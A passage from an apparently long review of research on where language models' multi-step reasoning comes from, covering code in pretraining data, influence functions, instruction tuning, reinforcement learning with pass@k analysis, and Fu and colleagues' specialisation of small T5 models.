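|---|---|---|
| Petty and colleagues | GitHub source files, including their comments | Web pages, with most code-like material filtered out |
| Aryabumi and colleagues | GitHub programs and markup such as HTML, and in some runs notebooks, discussion threads and synthetic problems | Web pages, books, scientific papers and Wikipedia, without GitHub or StackExchange |
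| Zhao and colleagues | Standalone programs without comments | Web pages, books, Wikipedia, mathematics and code-text mixtures |

StackExchange is a network of question-and-answer sites, many of them about programming. Aryabumi and colleagues removed it from their ordinary text because it is close to code. Their model with 0% code therefore lacked both programs and most explanations of programs. Adding code supplied both, since source files normally contain comments. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the explanations were always present, so pure code had less to add. On this reading, the results are compatible because the researchers measured different things.

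Some of Aryabumi and colleagues' other results fit this account. They trained models on web code alone, then tried replacing part of it with other data. Replacing 15% with GitHub issues, StackExchange threads and notebooks improved natural-language reasoning by 6.3%, though programming got worse. Replacing 20% with markup improved reasoning by 2.8%. The biggest gain, 9%, came from replacing 10% with synthetic programming problems. Aryabumi told VentureBeat, in *Code in pre-training data improves LLMs performance at non-coding tasks*, that the team had started from problem statements and produced formally verified Python solutions for them. But these models had no ordinary text in their training data, so almost any added prose might have helped them with questions in English. The gains from threads and notebooks are therefore weaker support for this account than they seem.

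None of these experiments removed the code-text mixtures while keeping the pure code. Zhao and colleagues say that mixtures better explain the benefits others had found, but they inferred this from how little effect pure code had and did not measure the effect of the mixtures. *REER-PT* (2026) comes closer to a direct test. It compares two 680-million-parameter models, one trained on ordinary documents and the other on the same kind of data with passages of reasoning inserted. The inserted reasoning raised scores on two logic and procedure tests by 0.36 to 0.60 points but lowered all three programming scores. A likely reason for the lower programming scores is that explanations inserted in the middle of a program break it up. The way people naturally write about code, in notebooks and answers to questions, may therefore matter more than having text next to it.

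The experiments also tested different skills, and reading comprehension, multiple-choice arithmetic and competition mathematics could each respond differently to the same data. But two studies disagree even on the same benchmark, a set of science questions called ARC-Challenge. *The Magic Correlations* associates more code with better results on it, but all four of Zhao and colleagues' smaller models did better without pure code. This may be because *The Magic Correlations* compared different amounts of code and never went below 25%.

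Zhao and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell code from ordinary text, then used it to select the mathematical documents that looked most like code. These documents laid out their solutions in steps, with subgoals, indented derivations and checks. Using more of them, without increasing the total amount of mathematics, improved mathematics scores by 17.56% on average and MATH scores by 23.17%, though GSM8K scores fell by 6.29%. This is the best evidence in the paper that structured working is useful in itself. However, layout was not the only thing that changed, because the selected documents were also more than five times as long as those in the MATH collection (2,821 against 531 in the paper's measure of length).

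### Which features of code matter

Researchers can also study what models learn from code by damaging it and measuring the effect. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* reports 3,331 such experiments on models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 120,000 instructions with answers in code, on the same number with answers in ordinary language, or on a mixture. They then altered the code by stripping out the spaces, giving variables meaningless names, replacing keywords with nonsense words, shuffling the comments, or having another model rewrite the programs as pseudocode, flowcharts or numbered steps in English.

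Across 14 starting models, training on code or on the mixture beat both ordinary-language training and no further training in 64% of cases for natural-language tasks and 86% for mathematics and code understanding. Two of the four options included code, so chance alone would give about 50%. The natural-language result is therefore modest, while the result for mathematics and code understanding is more convincing.

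Changing the code's structure lowered performance more than changing its meaning, particularly in mathematics and programming. Models trained on code with misleading comments or an invented syntax often did nearly as well as those trained on the original. Training on pseudocode or flowcharts often worked as well as training on real programs, or better, except on code-writing tasks. Training on numbered steps in plain English generally worked worst.

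That last result fits poorly with Fu and colleagues' intuition that writing a program resembles solving a problem step by step. If the benefit came from the order of the steps, the same steps in English should help too. The models seem to benefit from something in the form of code, such as its regular layout or the way it marks loops and branches. However, the starting models had all been pretrained, very probably on data that included plenty of code. A small amount of fine-tuning may bring out behavior a model has already learned rather than teach it to reason.

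The kind of program matters too. *Not All Code Is Equal* (2026) describes fine-tuning models on sets of 8,087 examples sorted by complexity. Complexity was measured either by length or by the number of independent routes through the program, which increases by one with each "if" or loop. Code often gave better results than ordinary language on six reasoning benchmarks, but unevenly, and programs of intermediate complexity gave the best results. Very simple programs have little structure to learn from, while the most complex may be too hard to learn much from in a short period of tuning.

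In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) pretrained tiny networks, most with only two layers, on meaningless sequences generated by simple rules, then fine-tuned them on small tasks. Pretraining on nested brackets, such as "([{}])", helped a network retrieve an item from a long sequence. Brackets that matched but were not properly nested did not give this benefit. This fits Peter Liu's suggestion that closing a bracket in a program gives a model practice in looking back, since nesting forces it to keep track of which bracket it opened last.

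Other rules helped with other skills. Networks pretrained on some of these sequences learned multiplication better than a network pretrained on web text. Shinnick and colleagues also tested transferring only parts of the pretrained networks. When the pretraining rule just repeated its input, transferring the whole network gave 18.8% on the retrieval task, but transferring only the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the input, gave 99.0%. So a network can learn reusable operations from text that contains no knowledge. These operations are much simpler than solving a word problem, and nobody knows how many of them a large model learns from ordinary prose anyway.

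### Tracing written solutions back to training documents

All of these experiments change the training data and then measure scores. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) instead started from step-by-step solutions that models had written and asked which training documents had made those solutions more probable.

The exact way to find out would be to remove a document, train the model again and compare. With millions of documents, that is impossible. An influence function estimates the answer by asking what would happen if one document counted very slightly more in training. Let θ be the model's parameters, L(x, θ) its loss on document x, and f(θ) the log-probability that it gives to a particular solution. The influence of x on that solution is

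I(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

The rightmost term, ∇L(x, θ), measures how the loss on the document changes as each parameter changes, which determines the direction in which training on the document moves the parameters. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the overall training loss, and its inverse accounts for how much a move in each direction would raise the loss on the rest of the training data. ∇f(θ) measures how much the resulting movement would change the probability of the solution. The result is positive if the document made the solution more likely and negative if it made the solution less likely.

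H is far too large to compute for models with billions of parameters, so Ruis and colleagues approximated it and left out the attention layers. To check the method, they removed the most influential examples from a fine-tuning set and retrained a model. Its accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of examples at random.

They applied the method to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of 5 million pretraining documents. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones. The mathematical questions asked for two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, or the solution of a simple equation. For facts, the models relied on documents containing the answer, which appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the smaller model's questions and 30% of the larger one's. For the mathematical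 questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero, even though answers to some of the steps existed elsewhere in the sample.

The influential documents for the mathematics questions tended to show a method. A document that helped with one slope question usually helped with others that had different numbers. Among the top 100 documents for the slope questions, Ruis and colleagues found 7 that computed a slope in code, including a JavaScript function, and 13 that gave the formula in mathematical notation. At least one document with the method appeared for 16 of the smaller model's 20 slope questions and all 20 of the larger model's.

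StackExchange appeared about ten times as often among the most influential documents for mathematical questions as its share of the training data would predict, and other sources of code appeared about twice as often. This fits well with the idea that code with explanations is more useful than code alone. But the same sources were also over-represented among the documents that made the solutions less likely. Code therefore has a strong effect on how these models do mathematics, though it is unclear whether the effect is good overall.

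The sample may also have missed rarer and more influential documents. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely because the documents they found were so obviously relevant. They chose tasks that the models already solved at least 80% of the time, so their evidence is about where an existing ability came from and can't explain why a smaller model would lack it.

### The benefit of writing out the steps

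Fu and colleagues were trying to explain the benefit of chain of thought over answer-only prompting, and most of the experiments above don't measure that. Petty and colleagues asked for answers without worked examples, at one model size. Aryabumi and colleagues used two sizes and Zhao and colleagues used several, but both groups compared different models rather than two ways of prompting the same model. A model that is 3% better at choosing the right answer after training on code might gain more, less, or the same as before from writing out its steps.

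Ma and colleagues did make the comparison, for their two models with 2.6 billion parameters:

| Test and training data | Without steps | With steps | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, text only | 45.93 | 68.76 | 22.83 |
| Science, text and code | 46.06 | 70.30 | 24.24 |
| Analogies, text only | 32.24 | 69.55 | 37.31 |
| Analogies, text and code | 36.12 | 72.84 | 36.72 |

The model trained on code gained slightly more from the chain of thought in science and slightly less in analogies. Ma and colleagues took its higher scores as a sign that it makes better use of a chain of thought, but it had started out ahead on both tests. More importantly, the experimenters put the reasoning into the prompt, and each model only had to choose an answer. This tests whether a model can follow an explanation, which is considerably easier than producing one. That may be why even these small models gained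 so much, whereas small LaMDA models scored lower when they wrote their own steps.

*If LLM Is the Wizard, Then Code Is the Wand* (2024), a survey of code in language models, cites this experiment as evidence that code improves chain of thought. It also suggests that the advantage of training on code may shrink as models get smaller. If so, code would help explain the shape of the curve as well as the source of the ability, because large models would gain much more from code than small ones. Ma and colleagues' experiment can't show whether this happens, because both of its models have 2.6 billion parameters. None of these experiments measured the gain from written reasoning, with and without code in the training data, at several model sizes.

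Such a measurement has become harder to make since 2022. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026), which uses GSM8K and three other benchmarks, discusses models that write out reasoning without being asked. If a model does this when the tester wants only an answer, its answer-only score already includes some of the benefit of chain of thought, and the gain from asking for steps looks too small. The problem could be worse for the models that matter here, because a model trained on many notebooks and worked solutions may be more likely to show its working unprompted. It would then seem to benefit less from chain of thought than a model that answers directly unless asked for steps.

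## Whether later training creates reasoning or brings it out

Most of the experiments on code changed a model's pretraining data. Fu, Peng and Khot also considered the later stages of training. They thought that GPT-3.5 had all its abilities by the time OpenAI finished code-davinci-002. They wrote that the instruction tuning that followed "does not inject new abilities into the model" and only unlocked existing ones.

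### The argument from quantity

Fu and colleagues argued that instruction tuning brings out abilities rather than creating them, mainly because it uses so little data. OpenAI had reported about 77,000 instruction examples, while GPT-3 had trained on 300 billion tokens. If an example averaged 500 tokens, the instructions came to about one eight-thousandth of the pretraining text. For Google's Flan-PaLM, instruction tuning took 0.4% as much computation as pretraining. By the same reasoning, Fu and colleagues thought PaLM's training text contained enough code to give a model a new ability.

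They also saw a way to test the idea. If the original GPT-3 already had these abilities, then OPT, Meta's open imitation of it, should have them too, and tuning OPT on instructions and code should bring them out. But they doubted that code-davinci-002 descended from GPT-3, so they could have concluded little from a failure with OPT.

The amount of data used in each stage is weak evidence of whether later training creates reasoning or brings it out. Most pretraining text has nothing to do with word problems, so the fair comparison is between the tuning data and the worked solutions in the pretraining text, which nobody outside OpenAI could count. A small amount of text can also have a large effect if it shows a method, as Ruis and colleagues found with slope questions. *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects*, a mathematical analysis of the two stages, does support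 the idea that later training brings out reasoning. In its model, diverse and well-balanced pretraining data produce hidden abilities that post-training can activate. This shows that such activation is possible, but not that it happened in GPT-3.5.

Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026), in *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, point out that developers now use hundreds of billions of tokens for post-training, about as many as GPT-3's entire pretraining used. If the argument from quantity holds for 2022, today's post-training should be able to create abilities.

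### What would count as a new ability

A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so strictly speaking, later training never enables it to write something it could not have written before. Even picking tokens at random would eventually produce a correct proof. The distinction between creating reasoning and bringing it out therefore has to be one of degree.

Later training brings out an ability if the earlier model could already solve a problem with a good prompt or a feasible number of attempts, and training makes each attempt more likely to succeed. Later training creates an ability if the earlier model almost never solved the problem under any prompt or feasible number of attempts, and the later model often does. The distinction depends on how many attempts are feasible. A thousand attempts will probably produce a correct solution if each has a one in a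 hundred chance of success, but not if each has a one in a billion chance.

A solution should count only if its reasoning leads to the right answer, because a lucky guess is not evidence of ability. The problems must also be absent from the later training, or a memorised answer would look like a new skill.

### Examples in the prompt

One way to look for a hidden ability is to prompt the model better. Few-shot prompting relies on in-context learning, a model's capacity to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (Lu et al., 2023) examines whether this capacity explains the reported emergent abilities. According to Berti and colleagues, the study tested four model families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) on 22 tasks, separating the effect of the examples from that of instruction tuning.

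Without examples, the models did only slightly better than guessing on 20 of the 22 tasks. The exceptions were Hindu Knowledge, whose questions a model can answer from memory, and Nonsense Word Grammar, which tests grammar more than reasoning. Lu and colleagues concluded that emergent reasoning abilities depend on in-context learning, and that instruction tuning improves scores without producing genuine reasoning.

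Lu and colleagues agree with Fu and colleagues about instruction tuning but disagree about the underlying ability. Fu and colleagues describe it as a latent reasoning ability, whereas Lu and colleagues would call it a general capacity to follow examples. Their account also leaves the shape of the curves unexplained, because if emergent abilities are in-context learning, we still need to know why in-context learning gets so much better in larger models.

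Berti and colleagues doubt that the finding still applies, since later models score so highly, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet getting 96.4% on GSM8K. But those models had far more post-training, so their scores can't show whether they acquired something new or learned to use in-context learning without being shown examples. An older result is harder for Lu and colleagues to explain. The instruction-tuned text-davinci-002 did far better on GSM8K when the prompt told it to think step by step but gave no examples.

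Some experimental support for their view comes from Elhady and colleagues (2025), who continued the pretraining of Llama 2, a mainly English model with 7 billion parameters, on Basque text. They trained one version on Basque alone and the other on a mixture with 20% English. Both ended up about equally good at predicting Basque, but the Basque-only version lost nearly all its in-context learning within 2,000 training steps, as measured by puzzles such as inferring from examples that the task is to pick the largest number in a list. Its scores on Basque multiple-choice tests never rose sharply. The mixed version kept over 94% of its in-context learning, and its test scores rose by eight points between steps 2,000 and 4,000.

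So a model that loses in-context learning can lose other abilities with it. But by step 1,000, the Basque-only version's parameters had moved about 15 times as far from their starting values, and a change that large may have done much other damage.

### Reinforcement learning and repeated attempts

Instruction tuning trains a model to imitate good answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the method behind reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, instead trains the model on its own attempts. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the solutions with right answers more probable and the others less probable.

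A model that never solves a problem gets no reward for it and learns nothing from it directly. If the model makes eight attempts each time a problem comes up, and each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, it will solve the problem at least once only 0.8% of the time. This makes it plausible that reinforcement learning can only bring out what the model could already do.

Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For independent attempts, each with probability p,

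pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. If the chance per attempt is 0.1%, the model has about a 6% chance in 64 attempts and a 64% chance in 1,024. A benchmark score is the average over the benchmark's problems.

The model that leads at k = 1 can fall behind as k, the number of attempts allowed per problem, grows. For example, a base model might have a 5% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while a tuned version has a 90% chance on half of the problems and never solves the rest. The tuned model leads by 45% to 5% at k = 1. By k = 64, the base model leads by 96% to 50%.

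Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and a Llama model with 8 billion, with versions trained further with reinforcement learning. On six mathematics benchmarks, the trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems at k = 128. Results were similar on programming and visual problems. In a separate training run, the single-attempt score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

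Lucky guesses could produce the same pattern. Yue and colleagues used problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program guessing at random would have a 64% chance of getting the right answer at least once in 1,024 tries. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems, which a model solved in under 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME, it had one for five of six, excluding one unclear case. The AIME sample is tiny, but guessing can hardly explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a set of tests to count as a solution.

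They also measured how probable the trained model's solutions were under the base model. They used perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is lower for more probable text. The trained model's solutions had perplexities at the low end of the range for the base model's own solutions, which suggests that the base model would readily write them.

This is weaker evidence than the repeated attempts. It covers 16 solutions to each of only two problems, and an average can hide a decisive step that the base model would almost never take. For example, in a 1,000-token solution, one token with a probability of one in a million adds 13.8 to the total loss but only 0.0138 to the average, which raises the perplexity by 1.4%.

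Distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one, had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions scored clearly above its base model at every k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. Yue and colleagues concluded that distillation can bring in new ways of reasoning, while current reinforcement learning stays within what the base model can do. Reinforcement learning also did not make full use of the base model's ability, since with each of six algorithms, the trained model's score with one attempt was over 40 points below the base model's score with 256.

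### New combinations of known skills

Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to current methods and left open whether much more training would change it. Researchers at Nvidia argued in *ProRL* (2025) that it would. They reported that after prolonged reinforcement learning, a model solved problems on which the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it made. But it is hard to tell whether a solution is new or one the starting model could already produce, though very rarely, because the benchmarks are public and the pretraining data is undisclosed. Other researchers turned to artificial tasks, where they could control what the model had learned beforehand.

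Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, first taught a model a set of functions that change strings of letters. For example, if f reverses a string and g doubles each letter, applying f and then g turns "abc" into "ccbbaa". After reinforcement learning on combinations of two functions, the model could handle combinations it had not seen, including some with more than two functions. It could also combine skills in a different task if it already knew each skill. Training it to predict the next token on the same data produced none of these abilities.

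Yuan and colleagues explain that the kind of practice mattered, because reinforcement learning on single functions made the model very good at those functions but did not teach it to combine them. They also object to how others had used pass@k. In their view, the base model catches up with the trained model only on tasks where it already does well with many attempts, which leaves little for training to add.

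*Select and Improve*, a 2026 paper on post-training, reports a result that conflicts with theirs. Its problems chain together several small calculations, such as evaluating a function or finding the input that gives a certain value. During supervised fine-tuning (training on model answers), some models saw two-part chains and others saw only the separate calculations. All of them then went through reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts. The models that had seen two-part chains learned to do longer ones, but the others did not improve at all, although they could do every calculation in the chain.

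The two results may differ because the practice problems differed in difficulty. Yuan and colleagues' model practised on combinations of two, which it may occasionally have got right from the start. In *Select and Improve*, the models with no experience of chains started on chains of at least three, so they may hardly ever have earned a reward.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, found direct evidence that difficulty matters this much. They built problems from known elementary operations and controlled what their models saw at each stage of training. Reinforcement learning improved pass@128 only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the practice problems were at the model's "edge of competence", difficult but not out of reach. On problems like those in pretraining, it raised the single-attempt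 score but left pass@128 unchanged, according to Machine Learning at Scale's *The RL Training Recipe*, a summary of the study.

This would account for much of the disagreement. In mathematics, Yue and colleagues examined reinforcement learning that mostly used the training problems of GSM8K and MATH. Large base models can already solve many problems of that kind if they try often enough, so on this view these are the problems where reinforcement learning can create the least new reasoning ability.

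The edge of competence can also move during training. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* offers a theoretical account of how. If the training problems cover a smooth range of difficulty, the model learns the easiest first, which makes slightly harder ones solvable often enough to earn rewards, and so on up the range. If the range has a gap, progress stops for a long time and then resumes abruptly. Gaps in problem difficulty alone can therefore produce a plateau followed by a rise during reinforcement learning, with no change in model size.

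Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) provide the clearest case of later training coming close to creating reasoning. They pretrained a model on simple rules for rewriting strings of symbols, so they knew exactly what its training data contained and could check every step it wrote. They then rewarded it only for correct final answers. It learned to solve new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with many more attempts. Rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model on its own correct solutions, helped early on, but the gains then levelled off. With enough attempts, though, the pretrained model would presumably have found some of the solutions to the new problems too.

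A model that solves a problem with a longer chain of steps may only be repeating a familiar pattern, not combining skills in a new way. In *How does RL induce skill composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora separate the two with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 13 from 2, 3 and 7 as 2 × 3 + 7. They do this by sorting solutions by the shape of the calculation. Experiments that test only longer chains can't settle whether a model has learned to combine skills in general.

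Under the definition above, a combination of familiar steps is a new ability if the earlier model practically never produced it. This applies to chain of thought because solving a primary-school word problem is mostly a matter of arranging familiar steps in a new way. Fu and colleagues' choice between injecting and unlocking leaves out this case, in which pretraining supplies the steps and later training teaches the model to combine them.

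### Post-training without pretraining

If post-training only unlocked existing abilities, it should not help a model that has none. Hassid and colleagues tested this by training models with the Qwen2.5 architecture, starting from random parameters, on about 100 billion tokens of worked solutions. They trained one set of models on mathematics and another on programming. For comparison, they gave the same training to models first trained on 10 billion tokens of general text, and to the ordinary Qwen2.5 base models, which had been trained on 18 trillion tokens. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt. The mathematics score is an average over four sets of competition problems, and the programming score is from LiveCodeBench, a competitive programming benchmark.

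| Parameters | Mathematics: no pretraining / 10 billion tokens / full | Programming: no pretraining / 10 billion tokens / full |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 24.7 / 18.8 / 38.8 | 35.0 / 29.7 / 49.2 |
| 3 billion | 24.9 / 30.1 / 45.9 | 41.5 / 41.6 / 55.6 |
| 7 billion | 27.1 / 39.2 / 47.9 | 44.4 / 52.3 / 58.7 |
| 14 billion | 29.0 / 42.2 / 44.8 | 51.0 / 53.9 / 60.3 |

The models without pretraining did far better than the base models without post-training. Even with lenient marking, the 14-billion-parameter base model solved only 4.3% of the mathematics problems and 8.8% of the programming ones. So post-training can create an ability to solve hard problems in a model that has no ability from pretraining to bring out. Both sets of worked solutions had also been filtered to remove problems that closely resembled the tests, which makes simple memorisation less likely.

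This doesn't refute what Fu and colleagues said about GPT-3.5. The mathematics data contained about 3.2 million questions with answers, compared with OpenAI's 77,000 instructions, and the answers included long passages of reasoning. Other models often generate datasets of this kind. The student model had no pretraining but its teacher did, so this is closer to distillation than to a model learning to reason on its own. Hassid and colleagues add that reinforcement learning could not start from random parameters in this way, because the model has to produce some correct solutions before it can be rewarded for them.

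Their data also include a clear case of training bringing out an ability the model already had. On MATH-500, the 7-billion-parameter base model scored 4.2% when its answers had to be in the required format and 61.8% when the marking was lenient. After post-training on mathematics it scored 93.6%, so well over half of the apparent gain under strict marking came from presenting answers properly. On the harder competition problems, lenient marking raised the base model's score only from 0.2% to 4.8%, and post-training took it to 47.9%, so format explains little of that gain. The base model might have closed some of the gap with hundreds of attempts, but Hassid and colleagues stopped at five, which gave 13.3%.

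The models without pretraining did poorly at programming when trained on mathematics, and vice versa. The fully pretrained models failed in a similar way after training on one subject, so these results do not show that pretraining makes reasoning general. Developers normally mix subjects in post-training, but Hassid and colleagues did not test whether a mixture would help.

In most of the larger models, pretraining on only 10 billion tokens of general text closed between 25% and 84% of the gap in scores between no pretraining and full pretraining. Hassid and colleagues suspect that the text mainly gave the parameters a better starting point and taught basic language. At 1.5 billion parameters, this short pretraining lowered the scores, and they do not explain why.

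Many developers now add a stage called mid-training between pretraining and post-training that uses a large share of mathematics, code and science data. IBM Research's *How an extra training step can unlock AI's reasoning power* reports more than 500 controlled experiments in which this stage made reasoning scores three to four times as high. *OctoThinker*, a study of Llama and Qwen models, found that good mathematical text in mid-training improved both the base models and the results of later reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues found that mid-training followed by reinforcement learning worked much better than reinforcement learning alone with the same amount of computation. A "base model" may therefore already have had a good deal of training in reasoning, and an ability that reinforcement learning brings out may have come from mid-training.

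Model size mattered less in Hassid and colleagues' experiment than the scaling curves of 2022 would suggest. Without pretraining, the mathematics score rose only from 24.7% to 29.0% between 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters, though programming improved more. The smallest model learned without difficulty when trained on only one subject. Fu and colleagues had found something similar on easier problems in *Specializing Smaller Language Models towards Multi-Step Reasoning*, where they distilled GPT-3.5's reasoning into small models.

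## Limited capacity spread over many tasks: the second Fu et al. proposal

In *Specializing Smaller Language Models towards Multi-Step Reasoning*, published in January 2023, Yao Fu and four co-authors proposed that small models fail at multi-step reasoning because they spread their limited capacity over the whole range of their training text, leaving too little for any demanding skill. Large models, on this account, have room for many abilities. If the proposal is right, a small model should reason fairly well once further training concentrates its capacity on reasoning, at the expense of its other abilities. Fu and his co-authors called this specialisation.

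### Concentrating a small model on word problems

Fu and colleagues used distillation. For each of the roughly 7,000 training questions in GSM8K, they used code-davinci-002, the GPT-3.5 model they had rated most highly in their earlier essay, to generate 40 step-by-step solutions. They kept the solutions that ended in the right answer, about 130,000 or a little under half. The student models were Google's T5 models and their instruction-tuned versions, FlanT5, with 250 million, 760 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. FlanT5's instruction tuning had already included some worked reasoning.

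At each token, the students learned to match the probabilities that the teacher gave its five most likely candidates, rather than just copying the teacher's text. OpenAI's service disclosed only those five probabilities. Matching them sped up training but made little difference to the scores.

Fu and colleagues then tested the students on GSM8K, on three other sets of primary-school word problems, and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 26 varied tasks such as working out dates and judging causes. The students never trained on the three other sets, though some problems from them helped to decide which saved copy of each model to test. These are FlanT5's scores, in percent, before and after specialisation:

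| Parameters | GSM8K | Other word problems (average) | BIG-Bench Hard, answer only | BIG-Bench Hard, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 3.0 / 13.4 | 5.0 / 21.6 | 24.2 / 3.1 | 25.9 / 0.1 |
| 760 million | 6.9 / 20.2 | 10.0 / 27.6 | 30.3 / 6.5 | 30.9 / 0.3 |
| 3 billion | 13.5 / 22.4 | 20.8 / 31.5 | 39.9 / 3.2 | 35.8 / 0.0 |
| 11 billion | 16.1 / 27.1 | 42.6 / 45.4 | 47.4 / 19.6 | 41.8 / 0.0 |

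The gains on the other word problems show that the students learned more than the answers to GSM8K. They didn't have to generalize far, though, since those problems differ from GSM8K mainly in what they count, such as animals instead of fruit. The gains were also smaller for the larger models, and on one of the three sets the 11-billion-parameter model fell from 39.7% to 35.6%. That fits the hypothesis, because a model with more capacity should benefit less from concentrating it on one task.

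Fu and colleagues point out that their specialised 11-billion-parameter model averaged 40.8% over the four sets of word problems, against 35.9% for LaMDA with 137 billion parameters. But FlanT5 at that size already averaged 36.0% before specialisation. It had caught up with LaMDA through instruction tuning on a wide range of tasks, which is the opposite of specialisation. At 3 billion parameters, plain T5 solved 0.73% of the GSM8K validation problems, FlanT5 solved 13.5%, and specialised FlanT5 solved 23.8%. More than half of the improvement therefore came from broad training, which fits poorly with the idea that spreading capacity over many tasks was the problem.

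### A straight line or a lower threshold

Fu and colleagues also wrote that, after specialisation, accuracy rises log-linearly, meaning by the same number of points for each tenfold increase in parameters. Since accuracy on an emergent ability should stay flat and then jump, they concluded that chain of thought "might not be an emergent ability".

Their validation scores on GSM8K allow a check. If a model with N₁ parameters scores s₁ and one with N₂ parameters scores s₂, the slope per tenfold increase in size is

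slope = (s₂ − s₁) / log₁₀(N₂ / N₁)

| Specialised model | 250 million | 760 million | 3 billion | First slope | Second slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlanT5 | 15.2 | 21.8 | 23.8 | 13.7 | 3.4 |
| T5 | 14.2 | 16.2 | 20.6 | 4.1 | 7.4 |

On a log-linear curve, the two slopes in each row would be equal. Instead, FlanT5's improvement slows to a quarter of its earlier rate, while T5's nearly doubles. Some of this is noise, because with 500 validation questions a score near 20% has a standard error of about 1.8 points. A 2-point difference may therefore be due to chance. The FlanT5 test scores, which include the largest model, lie closer to a line. A line from the smallest model to the largest would put the middle two at 17.4% and 22.4%, and they actually scored 20.2% and 22.4%. The specialised models improve with size, but three or four model sizes are too few to establish the shape of the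 curve.

It is also unclear how much of a flat curve specialisation had to straighten. Before specialisation, T5 was flat, scoring 1.8%, 0.85% and 0.73% from the smallest model to the 3-billion-parameter one, but FlanT5 was already climbing, from 3.0% to 6.9% to 13.5%. After specialisation, even the smallest model of either kind scored well above zero. Any remaining flat stretch would lie below 250 million parameters, where Fu and colleagues had no models.

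Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, looked at that flat stretch directly. They wanted to predict when larger models would start to succeed at a task on which every existing model scored at chance. They took saved copies of the OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and compared few-shot prompting with fine-tuning on four benchmarks, including GSM8K and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. They ranked the copies by pretraining loss instead of size, and described each curve as

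score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

Here L is a model's pretraining loss, B is the score at the flat bottom of the curve, E is the loss at which the score starts to rise, and A is the steepness of the rise. Fine-tuning raised E, so weaker models, which have a higher loss, began to improve. The curve kept its flat part and its bend. More fine-tuning data moved the bend further, approximately following

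E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, α and C are fitted constants. Setting D to the handful of examples in a few-shot prompt then gives a prediction of where models without fine-tuning will start to improve. Using only the 3-billion-parameter copies, Snell and colleagues located the bend to within 0.1 units of loss on all four benchmarks. On GSM8K and MMLU, they could do this with models that had used about a quarter of the computation needed to reach it.

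Specialisation probably moved the threshold in Fu and colleagues' curves below the size of their smallest model. Wei and colleagues had expected thresholds to fall, and gave the example of a 1.3-billion-parameter OpenAI model that, after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, human raters preferred to much larger models. Wei and colleagues based their definition of emergence on curves for prompted models, whereas Fu and colleagues measured what models could do after training on 130,000 solutions. The threshold for an ability can differ between prompted and tuned models. Fu and colleagues' results do, however, undermine the belief that reasoning required around 100 billion parameters.

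### The part played by the teacher

The students learned from reasoning written by a much stronger model, which is help that an ordinary small model lacks. Snell and colleagues show that fine-tuning can move the threshold without this help. They used the GSM8K training set, whose solutions were written by people.

The teacher matters more for the claim about capacity. If a 760-million-parameter model can learn to solve a fifth of the problems in GSM8K, it has enough parameters for that much skill. It may have lacked the skill before because its capacity was spread over too many tasks, as Fu and colleagues proposed, or because it had seen too few worked solutions. Specialisation changed both at once. Separating the two explanations would require training two small models on the same 130,000 solutions, one on those alone and the other with many general tasks mixed in. If capacity is the limit,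 the second model should be worse at word problems, and the gap should narrow as the models get larger.

In Fu and colleagues' comparison of starting points, specialised FlanT5 beat specialised T5 at all three sizes in the validation scores, although more of FlanT5's training had been on other tasks. They think instruction tuning brings out what a model can already do, which makes the model a better starting point. That explanation is sensible, but it implies that the wider training helps the model rather than using up its capacity.

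### Why the other abilities disappeared

The drop on BIG-Bench Hard looks like the best evidence for a trade-off between general and specialized abilities. The 11-billion-parameter model gained 11 points on GSM8K, but its chain-of-thought score on BIG-Bench Hard's general tasks fell from 41.8 to 0. Fu et al. took this as confirmation that small models have to give up their general abilities to gain a special one.

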